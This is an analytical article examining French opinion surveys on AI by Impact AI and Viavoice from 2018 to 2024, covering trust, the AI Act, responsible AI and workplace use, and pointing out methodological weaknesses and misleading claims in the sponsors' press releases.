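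In Cluster17's *Rapport des Français à robotisation et à l'IA* (2023), a poll for the magazine *Le Point*, 49% of workers thought that an AI like ChatGPT could do at least part of their job. Managers and professionals were the most likely to think so, at 62%, compared with 24% of manual workers. Of all the workers who thought so, 38% felt threatened, but the share was lower among managers and professionals (26%) than among clerical and service employees (45%). The figures on feeling threatened need some caution, because 40% of the same group answered "never" when asked how soon AI could do part of their work. Either many people contradicted themselves or Cluster17 put the follow-up questions to more people than its labels indicate.

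Employers who already used AI were more positive than employees. In *Les employeurs face à l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2023), a survey by the French public employment service, Pôle emploi, 74% of these employers reported a good effect on skill development. In Viavoice's survey, half of employees expected a good effect on their own skills. But the employers were describing what they had seen in their own companies, while most of the employees were saying what they expected to happen.

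### Viavoice's summary and the press

Viavoice reported the fall in image and trust prominently, putting the changes since 2020 on the first page of key figures. In the heading, it interpreted them as showing a need for "initiatives favouring trust", which Impact AI exists to provide. Other parts of the summary are more favourable to AI than the tables. Viavoice wrote that "only" 15% of adults were opposed to AI's development, without mentioning there that the figure had been 9%. It also wrote that hopes for AI were often growing, which is true of several questions about work but not of the survey as a whole.

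Impact AI's report gives no earlier figures beside two results that had declined, so the declines are easy to miss. Across the six sectors that Ifop had also covered, an average of 67% of adults expected AI to play an important role in daily life, down from 76% in 2020. Excluding people who gave no answer raises the 2023 average to 73%, which removes most of the fall. The share of employees who wanted to learn more about AI at work, which Impact AI had made one of its main findings in 2020, fell from 67% to 58%, or to 61% with the same exclusion.

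Searches found no press coverage of the 2023 edition. Journalists had many other polls on AI to choose from that spring, including the one *Le Point* had paid for, but it is impossible to tell whether that explains the lack of articles.

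## The 2024 survey of employees on regulation and responsible AI

For the November 2024 survey, Viavoice interviewed 1,000 people, all private-sector employees. It dropped the questions on image and trust, so there are no later figures on whether the 2023 decline continued. Impact AI published the results on 14 January 2025, with KPMG in France and the bank BNP Paribas as partners. The association's president, Christophe Liénard, expected the international AI summit planned for Paris in February to give momentum to the association's work that year.

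The employees surveyed in earlier editions included public-sector workers, who tended to like AI less. In Impact AI's 2023 survey, 40% of employees in public administration had a bad image of AI, compared with 28% of all employees. Leaving them out would make employees seem more positive about AI even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Regulation and the AI Act

Almost three quarters of the employees (74%) thought it necessary to regulate the development of AI, while 18% did not and 8% didn't know. Support was 85% among the half of the sample who had ever used AI, which implies about 63% among the others. Viavoice didn't say what regulation might cover or cost, so an employee who wanted to ban certain uses and one who wanted a few technical standards would both have answered yes.

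Viavoice also asked about the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. According to Moreau and colleagues, respondents first read a short description of how the law sorts AI into four categories of risk, bans systems with unacceptable risks, such as social scoring and manipulative AI, and requires transparency from systems with limited risk. Afterwards, 57% called the law a good thing, 18% called it a bad thing and 25% didn't know.

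The share of employees opposed to the AI Act was the same as the share opposed to regulation in general. Support for the Act was 17 points lower, and the share who didn't know was 17 points higher. Employees therefore don't seem to have been more hostile to the European law, but many didn't feel able to judge it, even with a description.

The description probably raised the law's score, since few people would defend social scoring or manipulation. It explains only two of the four categories it mentions, leaving out "high-risk" AI, which carries most of the law's obligations and includes software that selects job applicants or evaluates workers. This part of the law is the most likely to affect employees and to cost their employers money, so the 57% can't be taken as approval of the whole law.

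Asked how companies should manage the risks of AI, 36% of employees wanted a balance between innovation, security and responsibility. Another 21% wanted to put ethical principles first, 10% wanted to put innovation first, and 10% wanted to measure the impact of every project, while 23% didn't know. Moreau and colleagues interpret the most common answer as a plea for responsible AI that doesn't constrain companies or economic life. But the answer didn't mention constraints, and hardly anyone objects to a balance. About twice as many employees put ethics first as put innovation first.

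### Risks employees saw in their own companies

Employees could name several risks of AI in their company. They most often named its impact on jobs (41%), the confidentiality of data (33%) and excessive dependence on AI (31%), followed by breaches of regulations (24%) and a lack of transparency (23%). Only 11% named the environment. The impact on jobs was also the most common first answer (21%), ahead of confidentiality and dependence (14% each).

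The 2024 results don't show that jobs had become a greater worry since 2023, because the new list left out the two most common reasons for a bad image of AI in 2023, malicious use and loss of human control. Viavoice also gave respondents no way to say that they saw no risk, so some of the 21% who answered "don't know" may have meant that.

People who had used AI at work were about as likely as others to name jobs as a risk (43%). They named all the other risks a little more often than the average employee, partly because only 8% of them answered "don't know".

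### The definition of responsible AI

Before asking about responsible AI, Viavoice defined it for respondents as AI that respects ethical principles, guarantees transparency, minimises risks and bias, favours social inclusion and data protection, and can explain its choices. The definition added that responsible AI aims to improve human well-being without causing social, environmental or health damage. Of the employees surveyed, 25% then called the development of responsible AI indispensable and 38% called it desirable.

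The definition lists only advantages and omits the possibility that such AI might cost more, take longer to build or do less. To its credit, Impact AI printed the full definition in a footnote to the press release.

Surprisingly, given this definition, 28% still found responsible AI undesirable or useless, 10 points more than opposed regulation. The figure was 33% in companies with fewer than 20 employees. These people may not have wanted more AI of any kind, or may not have believed that AI could match the description, but Viavoice didn't ask them why.

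The survey asked employees why they might use responsible AI; 44% said that it made their work more efficient and 39% that it helped them make better decisions. Moreau and colleagues conclude that responsibility is an additional asset, not just a safeguard. However, efficiency and better decisions are reasons to use any AI, and Viavoice didn't ask the same question about ordinary AI. Fewer employees chose the reasons that set responsible AI apart, namely that it uses fewer resources (32%), is transparent (31%) or is ethical (30%).

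The report also claims that the desire for responsible AI grows with use, because 83% of people who had used AI at work wanted it, against 63% of all employees. Like the 2018 and 2023 surveys, this one was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show that use caused the difference. Occupation may explain part of it, since 47% of employees in higher-level occupations had used AI at work, compared with 21% in lower-level ones.

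Moreau and colleagues understate how much users differ from other employees. They write that 66% of users expect responsible AI to make their work more efficient, compared with 44% of "the others", but the 44% includes users. Without them, it would be about 34%.

### What employers were doing

By November 2024, 45% of private-sector employees had used AI in their private lives and 31% at work. Half had used it in at least one of these settings, and the figures imply that 26% had used it in both, although a heading in the report describes the whole 50% as having done so. In May 2023, 30% of employees told Viavoice that they had used AI at work. Use at work may therefore have grown little in those 18 months, although the 2023 question was about "products or services" involving AI and the 2023 sample included public-sector workers.

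Only 28% of employees had ever been "sensibilisé" (made aware) to the use of AI at work, which could mean anything from taking a course to receiving an email. The figure was 51% among managers.

| | All employees | Had used AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Know, at least roughly, what their company is doing to comply with the rules on responsible AI | 23% | 52% |
| Say their company has an ethics charter for AI | 9% | 25% |
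| Say their company has a contact person or ethics committee for AI | 9% | 25% |
| Average rating of responsible AI in their company, out of 10 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

Some companies probably had charters that their employees didn't know about. If 25% of people who had used AI at work knew of one, only about 2% of the others did. The report and the press release both say that 9% had a charter "and/or" a contact person or committee. But the survey asked about these in two separate questions, and the figure was 9% for each, so the share with at least one could be from 9% to 18%.

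The average rating of 4.1 is hard to interpret. The question gives a scale from 1 to 10, but the note below it explains what 0 means. The published ratings add up to 100% with no "don't know" answers, yet 77% of the same employees couldn't say what their company was doing to comply, so most of them must have been guessing.

A low rating may also mean that the company didn't use AI. According to *Le taux d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle multiplié par trois*, published by Insee, France's national statistics institute, 18% of firms used AI in 2025, up from about 10% in 2024, the year of the survey. Large firms were much more likely to use it, which may be why employees of companies with more than 250 staff gave a higher average rating (4.9).

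Viavoice asked the 229 people who knew of their company's efforts what those efforts were. Of this group, 60% mentioned procedures for managing risks (about 14% of the whole sample) and 55% mentioned training (about 13%).

Only 18% of employees thought responsible AI would strengthen relations with clients, and the same share thought it would complicate negotiations. Another 31% expected no effect, and 33% didn't know. Impact AI left these figures out of its press release.

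### Who should guarantee or regulate AI

Several editions since 2018 have asked who should keep AI trustworthy, but the wording and the choices have changed. Ifop allowed one answer in 2018. Respondents could give two in 2020 and 2023, which makes the totals for those years larger. For example, 24% chose technology companies in 2018 and 29% did in 2023, but the share fell if only first answers are counted.

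| First choice of French adults | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of these together | 26% | 28% | 22% |
| Technology companies | 24% | 22% | 17% |
| Scientists and experts | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Public authorities | 8% | 10% | 19% (French 11%, European 8%) |
| Civil society | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| None | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| No answer | not shown | not shown | 8% |

Technology companies' share probably did fall between 2018 and 2023. Even when people who gave no answer are excluded, it was 5 or 6 points lower in 2023, and chance could explain a drop of only about 3. When second answers are counted, scientists came first in both 2020 (39%) and 2023 (32%).

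Public authorities appear to have gained much more, but Viavoice split them into French and European authorities, which gave respondents two ways to choose them. In 2020, Ifop placed the European Union under civil society, along with the OECD and the UN. The combined share of public authorities and civil society still rose from 16% to 24%. Viavoice also asked who was most "legitimate", whereas Ifop asked who was most "credible". A government may well seem more legitimate than competent, so the new wording could account for part of the rise.

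In 2024 Viavoice asked private-sector employees who was most legitimate to regulate AI. 30% chose an international body, 25% the State and 19% Europe, while 26% didn't know. Companies and scientists were no longer among the options, which makes sense for a question about regulation, but means the result can't show that employees had turned away from either. The 19% for Europe is compatible with the 57% who approved of the AI Act, because people can support a European law and still prefer a worldwide regulator.

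The share of adults who called the development of "trustworthy" AI essential or important fell from 73% in 2020 to 67% in 2023, while the share who called it secondary or unimportant rose from 17% to 28%. Viavoice described the result as stable, but only the share who answered "essential" was stable (33% in 2020 and 30% in 2023). Among people who gave an answer, the share who called it essential or important fell from 81% to 71%, much more than chance would explain.

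One reason may be that the question no longer came with a definition. Ifop had first read people a list of seven criteria from a group of European experts, including human control, security, privacy and transparency. The 2023 report includes no such list with the question.

In 2020, 84% of people who trusted AI said making it trustworthy was essential or important, compared with 52% of people who distrusted it. The high figures for trustworthy AI, like those for responsible AI in 2024, therefore probably don't mainly reflect demand from worried people.

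### The press release

The release's title says that 74% of employees "en France" want AI to be regulated, although the survey covered only the private sector. Liénard went further and said the results showed how sensitive "the French" were to responsible and ethical AI. The release's first paragraph describes the sample correctly.

The clearest distortion is in the ranking of countries that employees saw as winners in AI's development. Impact AI based the ranking solely on the answers of people who had used AI, but said so only beside the figure for the United States.

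| Seen as "rather a winner" | All employees | AI users, as in the release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 53% |
| China | 34% | 42% |
| South Korea | 26% | 33% |
| France | 19% | 30% |
| European Union | 19% | 29% |
| Israel | 20% | 29% |

Among employees, 19% saw France as a winner and 17% saw it as a loser, though a reader would think that 30% saw it as a winner. Viavoice made its own mistake, giving the United States 44% in its summary and 40% in its table. It also ranked France fifth, although Canada, Germany and the European Union had the same 19%. It argued from this ranking that responsible AI could give France a distinctive place in world competition, but it hadn't asked employees whether they thought so.

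Impact AI also wrote that employees thought companies had the strengths needed to adopt responsible AI. Viavoice had asked people to name their company's main strengths, which assumes that it had some, and 49% answered "don't know". The strength named most often was the company's skills in using AI (28%), but a lack of those skills was also the obstacle named most often (30%). Viavoice took the 49% as proof that companies should do more to familiarise employees with responsible AI.

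Another claim is that nearly 8 in 10 employees thought responsible AI should respect people, their health, their well-being and their rights. The report contains no such figure. Only 83% of employees named any aim for responsible AI, so almost all of them would have had to choose at least one of the four answers on these subjects. This is unlikely, because the most popular aim, protecting personal data (36%), isn't one of the four.

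Searches found the report and the release only on a third party's website, not on those of Impact AI, Viavoice or the partners. Other pages confirm that the survey took place. The only press mention found is in ActuIA's profile of BNP Paribas, which says the report underscores the need to regulate AI in a way that balances innovation and ethics. The profile repeats the sponsors' interpretation without giving any figures.

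KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* cites the survey in discussing a pledge that 29 Impact AI member companies signed and presented at the labour ministry. KPMG describes its support for the pledge as a continuation of its work on the survey. The pledge's six commitments include dialogue with staff, investment in "human capital", non-discrimination and privacy. None mentions job losses, the risk that employees had named most often.

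### Workplace surveys since January 2025

Impact AI and Viavoice are also partners in aivancity's similarly named *The Observatory of Responsible AI Practices*. That project is a survey of 400 heads of companies with 20 to 500 employees, so it isn't a later edition of the series.

Other polls show that Impact AI's figures on use at work are now badly out of date. OUR(S)'s October 2026 article *Au travail, les usages fantômes de l'IA devancent les cadres* reports that 73% of employees use generative AI at work, while 45% say their company has deployed it, so at least 28% use it without saying that their company has deployed it. In November 2024, only 31% of private-sector employees had ever used any kind of AI at work. The samples may differ, but even in services, then the sector with the most use, the figure was only 41%.

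The 2026 figures come from the second study of an observatory of AI at work. The first was apparently Ipsos' *Observatoire de l'intelligence artificielle au travail* (2025), in which 14% said their company had rolled out generative AI to most employees and 22% to some. If the two studies are comparable, company deployment rose from 36% to 45% in a little over a year. Apec (2026), the French employment association for managers and professionals, found that half of them were using generative AI regularly at work by March 2026.

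Training may have improved too, but many employees still lack it. LeMagIT's *Les employés français plutôt optimistes face à l'IA* (2026) reports a study in which between a fifth and a third of employees under 45 had received no AI training, and half had no clear instructions on what to do with AI. In 2024, 70% of employees had not been made aware of AI's use at work. The newer figures look better, but they leave out older employees, who tend to use AI less.

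The increase in use hasn't made the public more optimistic about AI and work. Toluna Harris (2025) found that 51% of French people saw AI as a danger for the world of work and 37% as an opportunity. In 2023 the same pollster had found 49% and 36% with a similar question about employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA au travail* (2026) reports a later study by the consultancy AlterNego, which found that employees who use AI often see its benefits more clearly but don't trust it more.
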